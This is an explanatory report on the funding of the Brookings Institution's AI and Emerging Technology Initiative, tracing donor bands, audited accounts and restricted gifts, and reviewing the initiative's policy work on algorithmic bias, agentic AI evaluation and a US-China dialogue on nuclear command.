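# Who funds the Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative

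## What is the AIET Initiative, and how does money reach it?

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit public policy think tank in Washington, D.C., that dates from 1916. Its scholars write papers and books, testify before Congress and brief officials. It has five research programmes: Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, Governance Studies, and Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regions. Cecilia Rouse, the institution's president, wrote in Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) that its research is "an input to improved public policy". Because Brookings aims to influence policy, there is reason to ask who funds its research.

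The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (the AIET Initiative), which Brookings started in 2018, brings together AI work from across the institution. It has a director, a web page and an agenda, but it does not publish its own financial accounts. A donor who wants to support it gives to Brookings, which accounts for the money along with everything else it receives. This is the main reason it is hard to say who funds the initiative. A company can give Brookings a large sum, none of which goes to AI research, and scholars can produce AI research that appears under the initiative's name with money given for something else.

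### Origins and leadership

John Allen, a former general, became president of Brookings in October 2017 and resigned in June 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Brookings Institution*. He chose three "Presidential Research Priorities" for the whole institution to work on: the future of the middle class, AI and emerging technology, and American leadership in the 21st century. The priorities date from 2018, according to Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019), and the initiative grew out of the AI priority. In September 2018 Brookings began a paper series called "A Blueprint for the Future of AI". By the 2019 report, Brookings was planning workstreams on AI governance under Darrell West, then head of Governance Studies, on AI and bias under Nicol Turner Lee, and on AI and national security under Chris Meserole. The initiative also included a project on democracies and emerging technology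 that Alina Polyakova directed.

Brookings credits no founding donor for any of this in its annual report, though it thanks donors by name there for many other projects: the Hutchins Family Foundation for a centre on fiscal and monetary policy, Anne and Robert Bass for a centre on urban development, and the Ford Foundation for a study of China's global reach. The omission is only weak evidence that the initiative had no founding donor, because an annual report is partly a fundraising document and its editors choose which gifts to feature. Allen may have started the initiative with money already at the president's disposal, or a donor may have paid for it without being credited in the report.

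However, two of the gifts that Brookings featured that year paid for work on AI or emerging technology but were not gifts to the initiative. The Ford study of China covered AI among other areas of competition. Polyakova had just finished two years on a fellowship endowed at Brookings by David Rubenstein, a former chair of its trustees. She studied emerging technology, among other subjects, during the fellowship.

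Brookings has reworded the initiative's stated purpose somewhat over time. In 2019 it wanted the initiative to advance sound public policy and to "bridge the growing divides among industry, civil society, and the policy community", so technology companies were among the intended partners from early on. By August 2020 the aim was "good governance of transformative new technologies", according to the version reposted in AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020), and Brookings still used that phrase in 2025. The current web page puts more weight on measurement. Brookings argues there that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure" and that leaders lack standard methods to test, validate and monitor AI systems.

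That emphasis suits the current director, Elham Tabassi, whose appointment Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 and which took effect on 10 March. Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the first federal coordinator for AI standards. Tabassi was also the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a widely adopted guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. In its 2025 report Brookings credits the initiative under its new leadership with getting the institution to adopt a shared vision for its AI policy work. Meserole, an earlier leader, also served as the initiative's deputy director, according to an undated biography, Coursalytics' *Chris Meserole*.

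### A network of centres

The initiative does research of its own, but much of its job is to connect centres that already exist. Brookings lists seven of them on the initiative's page. The table below places each in its research programme. The spending figures, for the programmes as wholes, come from the audited accounts for the year to June 2025, Brookings' *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*. (Brookings' fiscal year runs from 1 July to 30 June and takes its name from the year in which it ends.)

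| Research programme | Programme spending, fiscal year 2025 | Centres on the initiative's page |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Studies | $22.5 million | Center for Regulation and Markets |
| Global Economy and Development | $20.3 million | Center for Universal Education; Center for Sustainable Development; Africa Growth Initiative |
| Foreign Policy | $15.4 million | Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology; John L. Thornton China Center |
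| Governance Studies | $14.1 million | Center for Technology Innovation |
| Brookings Metro | $12.8 million | None |

These centres have their own staff and budgets, and most of their work is not about AI. Donors can give to a centre directly. If the Center for Universal Education publishes a paper on AI in schools, that centre's donors probably paid for it, even if the initiative helped promote it.

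Even the list of seven is incomplete. Brookings describes the centres as part of a broader network, and Brookings Metro, which has no centre on the list, also contributes. An earlier version of the initiative's page, *Artificial intelligence and emerging technology*, carried a January 2025 publication co-written by Metro scholars Molly Kinder and Mark Muro. Tabassi, who directs the institution-wide initiative, is also a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development, and the accounts do not show which budget covers Tabassi's salary.

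Two plans on the current page will need their own funding. The "TechPolicy bridge" brings together people from technology, policy, civil society and universities who would otherwise rarely meet. The "AI capability hub", which Brookings describes mostly in the future tense, would give scholars AI tools and prepared data, and Brookings expects "a new cadre of technical analysts/data scientists" to take part. The hub looks more expensive than the bridge, which mainly requires events and staff to run them. Brookings already spends $73.7 million of its $105.2 million in annual expenses on salaries and benefits, and $3.9 million on information technology. Data scientists would add to both. The page lists no cost or funder for either plan.

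### The kinds of money

Think tanks such as Brookings sell very little. Brookings earned $450,000 from its press in fiscal year 2025, enough to cover the institution's costs for less than two days. Nearly all its other income comes from donors, from grantors who want particular work done, or from investments that earlier donors made possible.

A *restricted gift* is money for a named programme, project or purpose. According to Brookings' *Donor FAQs*, donors may direct a gift to a research programme, a centre or a policy area, or give to the President's Special Initiatives Fund. Since the AIET Initiative began as a president's priority, that fund would be a natural way for money to reach it, but Brookings does not connect the two in the FAQs or in its accounts.

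Suppose a software company promises the initiative a restricted gift of $900,000, in three yearly payments, with no conditions. Under the accounting rules that Brookings follows, it records the whole promise as revenue in the first year, less a discount for the payments still to come, and places it among its "net assets with donor restrictions". As the initiative spends the money, Brookings moves the same amount into the unrestricted column, on a line called "net assets released from restrictions", and reports the expense under whichever programme incurred it. The initiative's name does not have to appear in any of these entries. The company's name would appear in the *honor roll*, the list of donors in each annual report, in a band based on its total giving to Brookings that year. If the roll is based on cash received, as its heading suggests, the company would be in the $250,000–$499,999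 band in each of the three years. Readers could see roughly how much the company gave, but not what the gift was for.

*General support*, or unrestricted support, is money that donors give without specifying a purpose. In 2019 Brookings said this money lets scholars respond quickly to new events and pursue longer-term research that project grants do not fully cover. Much of it came from the trustees and from the individuals and companies in the Brookings Council, a donors' group. Some general support very likely reaches the initiative, at least by paying for rent, computers and communications staff. Nobody could trace that share to a particular donor, because no donor earmarked it.

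*Contracts* and conditional grants pay for defined work. The grantor can withhold the money or take it back if Brookings does not meet the terms, so Brookings records the revenue only as it meets them. At the end of June 2025, it had $27.9 million in conditional grants whose future payments depended on work still to be done. Once Brookings meets the conditions, it records these grants as revenue "without donor restrictions", even though the money was for a particular programme. The unrestricted column in its accounts is therefore larger than the general support it can spend as it chooses, by an amount it does not disclose.

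*Gifts in kind* are goods or services given in place of money. The honor roll combines them with cash and contracts in a single band, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor gave money or, for example, a software licence. This hardly matters for most think-tank research, but it could matter for the AI capability hub, because technology companies can donate computing time and access to AI models.

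The last source is *endowment income*. Brookings' endowment stood at $466.6 million in June 2025. Each year it draws an amount for operations by a fixed rule:

allocation = 0.7 × (last year's allocation, adjusted for inflation) + 0.3 × (5% of the spending funds' market value on the previous 31 December)

The weighting reduces the effect of market swings on the allocation. If the two parts start out roughly equal, a 20 percent fall in the value of the funds lowers the next allocation by only about 6 percent. The rule produced $23.0 million for fiscal year 2025. Donors had restricted the use of $6.9 million of that, and here too old gifts can pay for work on new subjects. Of the $106.0 million that Brookings must keep in perpetuity, $83.3 million is for chairs and fellowships. West held a named chair, the Douglas Dillon Chair, when Brookings put him in charge of the workstream on AI governance.

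### How large the whole is, and where the initiative disappears

Brookings took in $105.9 million in fiscal year 2025 and spent $105.2 million, according to its audited accounts. Of the revenue, $78.2 million came from contributions, grants and contracts, and donors had restricted $52.7 million of that. The remaining $25.5 million combines general support with conditional grants, so general support can't have exceeded that amount.

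Brookings tells donors in its FAQs that gifts and grants provide more than 80 percent of its revenue. In the 2025 accounts, this is right if gifts are counted as the $25.5 million plus the $60.1 million of restricted money that Brookings released for spending during the year. Together these make up 80 percent of the $106.4 million it had available without restrictions. New gifts alone were 74 percent of total revenue. Brookings could not run at its present size on its endowment, which covers a little over a fifth of its expenses.

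Brookings still has large reserves. Its net assets, meaning everything it owns less what it owes, were $509.9 million in June 2025. Donors had restricted the use of $236.7 million of that. About $163.0 million of the restricted money belongs to the endowment, so the restricted total overstates how much project money is waiting to be used. The other $73.8 million is money that donors have given or promised for particular purposes or periods and that Brookings has not yet used.

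For donor money, the closest entry in the accounts to the AIET Initiative is a restricted balance of $19.0 million for "Institutional and President's special initiatives". The initiative may well have a share in it, but the label covers other projects too. The figure is also a balance on one day, which could take several years to spend.

Brookings reports spending for each of its five research programmes and groups the remaining $4.8 million as "other programs". Its annual report breaks that sum down further, with $1.6 million going to "Institutional Initiatives", a heading that includes research across programmes. If all of the AIET Initiative's central costs fell under this heading, they could be no higher than $1.6 million. But Tabassi's position in Global Economy and Development suggests that some of them are recorded elsewhere, and the costs of the seven centres' AI work almost certainly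 are. Spending under the same heading was $9.2 million in fiscal year 2018 and $6.2 million in 2019, around the time of the launch. The fall since then doesn't establish that AI work was cut, because Brookings has never published how much of this spending was for AI.

Brookings does not give a separate budget for the AIET Initiative in its 2025 audited accounts, in its 2019 and 2025 annual reports, or on the initiative's page. These sources give Brookings' total spending to the nearest thousand dollars, but they don't show whether the initiative costs half a million dollars a year or five million.

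## Who has paid for the initiative, and how much?

The most direct evidence of who pays for the AIET Initiative is in the *funding statements* at the end of its papers, where Brookings names donors with a possible interest in a paper's subject. Two of these statements name Microsoft as a supporter of the initiative itself. They name no other supporter of the initiative and give no amounts. The donor lists do give amounts, but they cover Brookings as a whole.

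### Microsoft and the funding statements

The earlier of the two statements is in Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, part of the initiative's "AI and Bias" series. The paper dates from about the start of 2020, since it cites a study its authors prepared for a conference that year. According to the statement, Microsoft "provides support to" the initiative, while Amazon and Apple provide "general, unrestricted support to the Institution".

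The later statement is in Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy*, in the series "AI Governance". The paper dates from the middle of 2021, since it treats the EU's AI regulation, proposed that April, as recent and uses the name Facebook, which the company dropped that October. The wording about Microsoft is the same as in the earlier statement. The general donors are now Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. In both statements Brookings says that the findings are "not influenced by any donation".

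Brookings' donor lists show that Google and Facebook each gave between $250,000 and $499,999 in July to December 2019 (Brookings, 2020), and that Apple was still giving in the second half of 2021 (Brookings, 2022). The lists contradict what a reader might conclude from comparing the two papers, which is that Google and Facebook started giving between the two and that Apple stopped.

More likely, Brookings chooses which donors to name based on the paper's subject. The open-source paper discusses every donor in its funding statement. It covers Google's and Facebook's machine-learning software, IBM's and Microsoft's tools for detecting bias, and research grants that the NSF makes together with Amazon. The hiring paper mentions a screening algorithm that Amazon supposedly built and never used, but doesn't discuss Google or Facebook. It doesn't discuss Apple either, so the explanation isn't complete.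 Still, a company's absence from a funding statement is weak evidence that it gave nothing.

Brookings may also use the phrase "general, unrestricted" loosely. The NSF normally funds specific research proposals, so its support for Brookings was probably for a project. If Brookings used a standard phrase for the NSF, it may have done the same for some of the companies, and part of their money could also have been for a specific purpose.

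Microsoft was supporting the initiative around the start of 2020 and again (or still) in mid-2021. The statements don't establish when the support began or ended. According to the donor lists, Microsoft gave Brookings between $100,000 and $249,999 for all purposes in July to December 2019, and an amount in the same range in July to December 2021, so the initiative can't have received more than $249,999 from Microsoft in either half-year. That limit applies only to money received in those months. If Microsoft had paid for several years' work in March 2019, for example, the initiative could still have been spending that money when both papers came out.

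### How to read the donor lists

Brookings has published a list of donors, called the honor roll, in its annual reports since 1983. It covers a full fiscal year. Brookings also publishes a contributors list, which it updates after December and after June, to comply with a US House rule for witnesses at hearings. The parts of the rule that Brookings quotes on its testimony page concern federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments, but Brookings also lists companies, foundations and individuals. It warns that some of the money may relate to the subjects on which its scholars testify.

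The contributors list and the honor roll both count gifts in kind along with money, and both have an open-ended top band of $2 million and above. The main difficulty is that the December update covers only six months. Amazon.com is missing from the list for July to December 2022, but the honor roll for the full year, in Brookings' *FY23 Annual Report* (2023), puts it in the $500,000–$999,999 band. Amazon must have given nearly all of that between January and June 2023. A company's absence from a half-year list is therefore little evidence that it gave nothing that year, and its band there is only a minimum for the year.

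Absence from a recent full-year roll is stronger evidence, because Brookings does not grant anonymity to companies, corporate foundations or governments. A company missing from the fiscal year 2025 roll gave either nothing or less than $250, the smallest amount the printed roll covers. Absence is weaker evidence for the initiative's first years, because in the contributors lists from 2018 to 2021 Brookings said only that no anonymous donor was one that the House rule required it to disclose. That wording might have allowed an anonymous gift from a company, though there is no sign that Brookings accepted one.

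Individuals and nonprofits can still ask to remain anonymous. The 2025 donor roll lists 12 anonymous donors who each gave $100,000 or more, for a total of at least $5.25 million. A technology executive giving personally could be among them.

### Technology companies since 2018

The table below covers four large technology companies and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds the use of AI and data for public benefit. The first row comes from Brookings (2018). The heading of that list gives an end date of December 2018, but Brookings posted it in July, so the heading presumably should say June. The second row comes from Brookings (2019) and covers the half-year in which the initiative's paper series began. The row for late 2023 comes from Brookings (2024). The last row covers the first half of fiscal year 2026, although Brookings labels that update as fiscal year 2025.

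Amounts are in thousands of dollars, so "100–249" means $100,000 to $249,999. The table leaves out AmazonSmile and Give with Bing, two schemes through which customers of Amazon and Microsoft sent Brookings small sums.

| Period | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta (formerly Facebook) | McGovern Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2018 | 100–249 | 100–249 | 50–99 | 100–249 | Not listed |
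| July–Dec 2018 | 100–249 | 100–249 | Not listed | 25–49 | Not listed |
| July–Dec 2019 | 250–499 | 100–249 | 100–249 | 250–499 | Not listed |
| July–Dec 2021 | 250–499 | 100–249 | Not listed | 100–249 | Not listed |
| July–Dec 2022 | 500–999 | 2,000 or more | Not listed | 250–499 | 500–999 |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 500–999, plus 250–499 from Google.org | 2,000 or more | 500–999 | 250–499 | 500–999 |
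| July–Dec 2023 | 250–499, plus 2,000 or more from Google.org | Not listed | Not listed | 100–249 | 500–999 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Not listed | 100–249 | 500–999 | 250–499 | 500–999 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 500–999 from Google.org | Under 500, if any | 500–999 | Under 500, if any | Under 500, if any |

Nothing in the first two rows looks like a large founding gift from one of these companies. Google and Microsoft were giving in the same band the year before the launch, and neither moved to a higher band when the initiative launched. A John R. Allen, presumably the Brookings president who started the initiative, gave between $50,000 and $99,999 in the second half of 2018 and again in the second half of 2019. The lists do not connect those gifts to AI.

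Microsoft then gave at least $2 million in the six months to December 2022, eight times the top of its earlier band. This may have been a large gift to the initiative, which Microsoft was already supporting, but it could also have paid for a project elsewhere at Brookings or been a donation of software or computing services. Microsoft is missing from the list for late 2023, and by fiscal year 2025 it was back in its old band. That pattern would fit a single payment covering several years of support for the initiative about as well as a one-off gift for something else.

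Google's giving spiked in a similar way a year later. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, gave $2 million or more in the second half of 2023. Neither Google nor Google.org appears in the fiscal year 2025 donor roll, but Brookings may still have been using Google's money, since a 2023 grant could pay for research two years later. Google.org was giving again by the second half of 2025.

The group's giving fell, even allowing for the width of the bands. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Google.org together gave at least $3.5 million in fiscal year 2023 and at most about $1.75 million in fiscal year 2025. If Brookings' AI work expanded over those two years, new gifts from these companies probably did not pay for the expansion, though older gifts may have.

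Other technology companies gave less, and less regularly. Intel and the data-analysis company Palantir each gave between $50,000 and $99,999 in fiscal year 2018. IBM's foundation gave between $100,000 and $249,999 in the second half of 2021 and again in the second half of 2023. The chip designer Qualcomm gave an amount in the same range in late 2023 and in fiscal year 2025. Apple, which Brookings named in the hiring paper, is never listed as giving more than $49,999. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, three of the companies with the most at stake in AI policy, are not on the 2025 list, so they gave Brookings little or nothing that year.

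### Foundations and other nonprofit funders

The McGovern Foundation may well have funded the initiative. It first appears in the table for the second half of 2022, and it gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in each later full year shown. Because the foundation is interested in AI, some of this money probably paid for AI work at Brookings, but that work could equally have been at the Center for Technology Innovation.

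Fathom gave Brookings between $250,000 and $499,999 in fiscal year 2025. This is probably the AI governance nonprofit called Fathom, but the donor roll lists only the name. In fiscal year 2023, Brookings also received gifts from three organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that counts the risks of advanced AI among its main causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Founders Pledge each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Open Philanthropy gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Of the three, only Founders Pledge was still on the 2025 roll, at $50,000–$99,999. All three also fund work unrelated to AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in government and think tanks, gave between $25,000 and $49,999 in late 2023.

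Six older and broader foundations give more than most of these. Their bands are again in thousands of dollars.

| Foundation | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2025 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller | 2,000 or more | 1,000–1,999 | Under 500, if any |
| Hewlett | 500–999 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,000–1,999 |
| Carnegie | 500–999 | 500–999 | Under 500, if any |
| Ford | 500–999 | 500–999 | 500–999 |
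| MacArthur | 500–999 | 250–499 | 2,000 or more |
| Omidyar Network | 250–499 | 250–499 | Under 500, if any |

Together with McGovern, these foundations gave Brookings at least $4 million in fiscal year 2025, so looking only at technology companies would miss much of the money that might reach AI research. However, a donor's interest in AI doesn't establish that its gift funded AI work. MacArthur's giving rose from under $500,000 in fiscal year 2025 to at least $2 million in the following six months, not long after Elham Tabassi became the initiative's director. The timing suggests a possible connection to the initiative, but MacArthur has broad interests and could have been funding almost any part of Brookings.

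Carnegie Corporation of New York publishes the titles and dates of its grants, which provides a check on guesses based on the honor roll alone. Its page *Brookings Institution* lists 33 grants from 2004 to 2024, without amounts. Eleven date from September 2018 or later, and none of them mentions the initiative or AI. The only grant from fiscal year 2025 is for two years of support for the Foreign Policy programme, and it probably accounts for most of what Carnegie gave Brookings that year.

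Two of the Carnegie grants could still have helped AI work indirectly. In December 2022 Carnegie renewed its core support for Foreign Policy, listing topics that included the effects of "rapidly changing technology" on national security and competition between states. Foreign Policy contains two of the centres in the initiative's network, so this money may well have paid for AI research. But the grant was for Foreign Policy, so it would be wrong to count it as the initiative's income.

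The other grant may have helped start the initiative. In September 2016 Carnegie gave 35 months of core support to what it called the President's Strategic Initiative Fund, which Brookings had set up to respond quickly to events and seed new projects. The grant ran until about August 2019, so the initiative launched while it was active. If Allen drew on the fund to start the initiative, Carnegie helped pay for the launch without having chosen to fund AI, because it made the grant to mark Brookings' centenary. This is a guess, but it would explain why Brookings credited no founding donor.

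### What the bands add up to in one year

Fiscal year 2025 is the best year for an estimate, since there is a full-year roll and a set of accounts to compare it with. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm are the four technology companies that gave $100,000 or more and have the most direct business interest in AI policy. Adding the bottoms of their bands, and then the tops, gives:

lowest total = $500,000 + $250,000 + $100,000 + $100,000 = $950,000

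highest total = $999,999 + $499,999 + $249,999 + $249,999 = $1,999,996

Brookings' revenue that year was $105.9 million, of which the four companies supplied 0.9 to 1.9 percent. With McGovern and Fathom, the total is $1.7 million to $3.5 million, or 1.6 to 3.3 percent. These shares are approximate because Brookings appears to count multi-year gifts differently in its accounts and in the roll.

The initiative could have received less than the lower total or more than the higher one. If Amazon gave its money for research on regional labour markets and the other three gave general support, the initiative might have received none of it directly. It could also have had money from a foundation, an anonymous individual or the endowment.

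If Microsoft was still supporting the initiative in fiscal year 2025, it gave the initiative at most $249,999 that year, less than 0.25% of Brookings' revenue.

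## What policy work has the initiative produced?

From 2018 to about 2021, the initiative's writers mostly recommended AI rules for governments and companies to adopt. Since Elham Tabassi became director in 2025, the initiative has concentrated on the more basic problem of how to measure what AI systems do. Brookings claims the most influence for two other projects, one on nuclear weapons and one on federal procurement. Scholars elsewhere in Brookings led both, though the initiative has links to each.

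### Recommendations from the first years

In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, which Brookings published in April 2018, Darrell West and John Allen asked the US government to spend more on unclassified AI research, give researchers more access to data without compromising people's privacy, and create a federal advisory committee on AI. They were cautious about regulation, preferring broad principles to rules about particular algorithms, but they also wanted human oversight of AI systems and penalties for malicious uses. Their 2020 book, *Turning Point*, covers similar policy questions in fields such as health care, education and defence.

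West later led a series of papers by scholars inside and outside Brookings. Its purpose, according to Brookings' *AI Governance*, was to identify governance problems and "propose policy remedies". It includes the paper on open-source software. A second series, "AI and Bias", dealt with discrimination. Brookings also ran TechStream, an online publication for shorter articles on technology policy. Its articles covered too many subjects to form a single set of recommendations.

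### Testing algorithms for disparate impact

Mark MacCarthy's paper on fairness in algorithmic decisions, which Brookings published in "AI and Bias" around the end of 2019, is much more specific than West and Allen's agenda. It deals with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. US law forbids deliberate discrimination in many such decisions. It can also cover *disparate impact*, where a neutral procedure disproportionately harms a protected group without anyone intending it. Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve this, because other facts about a person, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for it.

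A lawsuit over disparate impact typically has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a procedure disproportionately harms a protected group. The company then has to show that the procedure serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative that would achieve the purpose with less harm. MacCarthy considers this search for alternatives the most important step and wants software developers to carry it out themselves before they use or sell a system.

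In hiring, a common rule of thumb is that the selection rate for one group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for another. Suppose a company's software selects 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 60 of 1,000 Black applicants. The rates are 10 percent and 6 percent. The second is 60 percent of the first, so the software fails the test. The company should then look for another way to screen applicants that works about as well and leaves a smaller gap.

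As an example of what happens without such tests, MacCarthy cites software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer used patients' past health costs to estimate their needs. Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. They made up 17.7 percent of the patients it recommended, but would have made up 46.5 percent with an unbiased algorithm. Routine statistical tests would have revealed the problem, but outside researchers came across it only after hospitals were using this and similar software to manage care for 200 million people.

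MacCarthy recommends that developers give customers the results of disparate impact tests along with their accuracy studies, and that companies tell the public when their systems have disproportionate effects. MacCarthy also says companies should consider letting outside researchers check the results, and should adopt a technical fix if it would reduce the disparity at reasonable cost. MacCarthy is less definite about disparities that come from inequality in the world rather than from a flaw in the model. Adjusting for those makes the system less accurate, and a court might treat the adjustment itself as discrimination, so MacCarthy presents the decision to adjust as a value judgement with legal risks.

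Companies could do all this voluntarily, but MacCarthy doubts that enough of them would. Courts had become sceptical of disparate impact claims, so companies had less reason to test their systems as a defence against lawsuits. MacCarthy therefore wants Congress to require the tests. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which did not become law, would have given much of the responsibility to the Federal Trade Commission. MacCarthy suggests amending the existing anti-discrimination laws instead, so that companies would disclose their assessments to the public and to the agencies that already enforce those laws. Congress could also give the agencies new powers to obtain data and share it with approved researchers. MacCarthy acknowledges that these agencies might lack the expertise to assess machine learning systems.

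### Measuring AI agents since 2025

The main publication under Tabassi so far is *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, which came out of an October 2025 workshop that Brookings held with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, for more than 40 experts. In it, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude that many existing tests don't suit AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions over time to reach a goal. An agent can behave differently each time it does the same task, so a single accuracy score is a poor measure of its reliability. Its training data may also have contained the test questions, and developers can tune it to do well on a known test without making it more useful or safer elsewhere.

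They recommend testing agents in conditions close to real use, through controlled pilots and trials with real users, and monitoring them after release. They want researchers to borrow methods from fields such as psychology and medicine for checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They also call for research on institutions, including other ways to fund independent evaluators and safety auditors, which they expect grants alone won't sustain.

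A legislator could turn MacCarthy's proposal directly into a bill, but not much of this research agenda. Its practical results are meant to come later. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* lists standard benchmarks, open-source testing tools and a roadmap for governing agents among the three institutions' goals.

Tabassi also opened an event in April 2026 on the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of data about AI, according to the transcript in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026). Other recent work is harder to assign to the initiative, because Tabassi often writes with scholars from elsewhere in Brookings. In June 2026, Tabassi, Nicol Turner Lee and Valerie Wirtschafter published an article on Pope Leo XIV's AI encyclical, listed in Brookings' *AI governance and its impact on democracy*. Tabassi also co-wrote "How are countries evaluating AI models?" with four others,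 published in October 2026 on Brookings' *TechTank* blog.

### The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence

Tabassi's four co-authors on that October article had also worked with Tabassi on the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which holds private discussions about how countries can coordinate their AI policies. Cameron Kerry, of the Center for Technology Innovation, and Joshua Meltzer have led it at Brookings. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for a network of separate efforts instead of consolidated global AI governance, because AI is changing so fast. Cooperation also has an economic purpose, since developers may have to build several versions of a model if every country has different rules. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* warns that the extra costs fall hardest on smaller firms.

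The initiative's link to the forum is clear for 2026, when Tabassi co-wrote the briefing for the forum's July dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) includes the briefing and a summary of the discussion. Participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators of AI beyond the government safety institutes, and more data on how AI systems perform in real use. Both points are close to Tabassi's agenda.

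The forum's main claim of influence dates from 2025. In its annual report for that year, Brookings says that Kerry and Meltzer submitted recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and that these "were reflected in" revised White House memos on how federal agencies buy AI. The initiative probably had little to do with the submission, since Tabassi started only five days before public comments closed on 15 March.

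Brookings doesn't say in the annual report which recommendations it means or where they appear in the memos. President Trump had already ordered the White House budget office in January 2025 to revise the memos, and the office issued them in early April, less than three weeks after comments closed. Officials could have used the submission in that time, but they could also have reached similar positions on their own or kept them from the Biden administration's earlier memos. A distinctive proposal that appeared in the submission and then in the memos, but nowhere earlier, would be evidence of influence, as would an official crediting the forum, but Brookings offers neither.

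### The Tsinghua dialogue and nuclear weapons

Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. It is a "Track II" dialogue, meaning the participants are experts, not serving officials. They had met 11 times by January 2025, when several of them described the work in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

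Chris Meserole recalled in the webinar that before the early rounds, each side wrote memos that included its understanding of how AI systems can fail. The memos helped to counter each country's belief that the other is ignoring the risks, which gives both a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios about military accidents involving AI in which either country could have been at fault. At in-person meetings, American and Chinese experts played through such scenarios on the same teams. The two sides also produced a glossary comparing their governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to agree on shared definitions.

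The initiative seems to have helped start the dialogue but not to have run it. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China Center, introduced Meserole as a former director of the initiative and "one of the key drivers" behind the dialogue. In 2019 Meserole was responsible for the initiative's planned work on AI and national security. But in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both delegations, Sisson names Brookings' Foreign Policy programme as the American convener. Brookings credits scholars from its China and Talbott centres, both in the initiative's network, with leading the dialogue.

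On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Brookings says in its annual report that this agreement "drew heavily on ideas developed in the dialogue" and that real-time input from Hass's team shaped the announcement. In the January webinar, Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, had said only that the two teams had found they agreed on the principle and that the presidents had since endorsed it.

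The published record supports Kahl's version. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in spring 2024, at least six months before the Lima meeting, reported that both teams believed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials would have found it useful to know that Chinese experts accepted this principle because, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Beijing was resisting nuclear arms talks at the time. Brookings says that Hass's team coordinated with officials in the Biden and Trump administrations, so the information probably reached them.

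But the principle predates the dialogue's 2024 report. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the United States had adopted it for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. He also writes that the Lima statement took more than a year of negotiation. He calls Track II talks valuable but doesn't mention Brookings or connect such talks to the statement. When a reporter asked him after the Lima meeting how Beijing's position had changed, he declined to speak for Chinese decision-making and did not mention the dialogue, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

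Sullivan's silence is weak evidence that the Brookings dialogue had no influence, since officials seldom credit think tanks for agreements between presidents. The Tsinghua centre had more reason to mention the dialogue, because it would have shared the credit. Yet Sun Chenghao, a fellow there, writes that the Lima consensus followed official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and describes Track II as a "supplementary channel". None of these outside accounts confirms that the dialogue affected the statement. It may well have made the subject easier for the two governments to discuss, but they could have reached the same wording without it.

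Brookings calls the statement a "groundbreaking agreement" in its annual report, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions that it "did not amount to a formal agreement".

### Citations and meetings

For most of its other AI work, Brookings points to citations and meetings. The table gives the main examples from its 2025 annual report.

| Scholar and work | Evidence of use | Type of evidence | Part of Brookings |
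|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Engler, open-source paper | *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Citation | The initiative's "AI Governance" series |
| Alex Engler, article on how governments can find algorithmic harms | Report of the House AI task force, December 2024 | Citation | Center for Technology Innovation |
| Chinasa Okolo and Marie Tano, article on responsible AI development | Report of the House AI task force, December 2024 | Citation | Center for Technology Innovation |
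| Darrell West, article on AI in the 2024 elections | Federal Communications Commission proposal on AI in political advertisements, July 2024 | Citation in a proposed rule | Center for Technology Innovation |
| Nicol Turner Lee | Listening sessions of the House AI task force | Meetings | Center for Technology Innovation |
| Elham Tabassi | Briefings for leaders in business and government | Meetings | The initiative |

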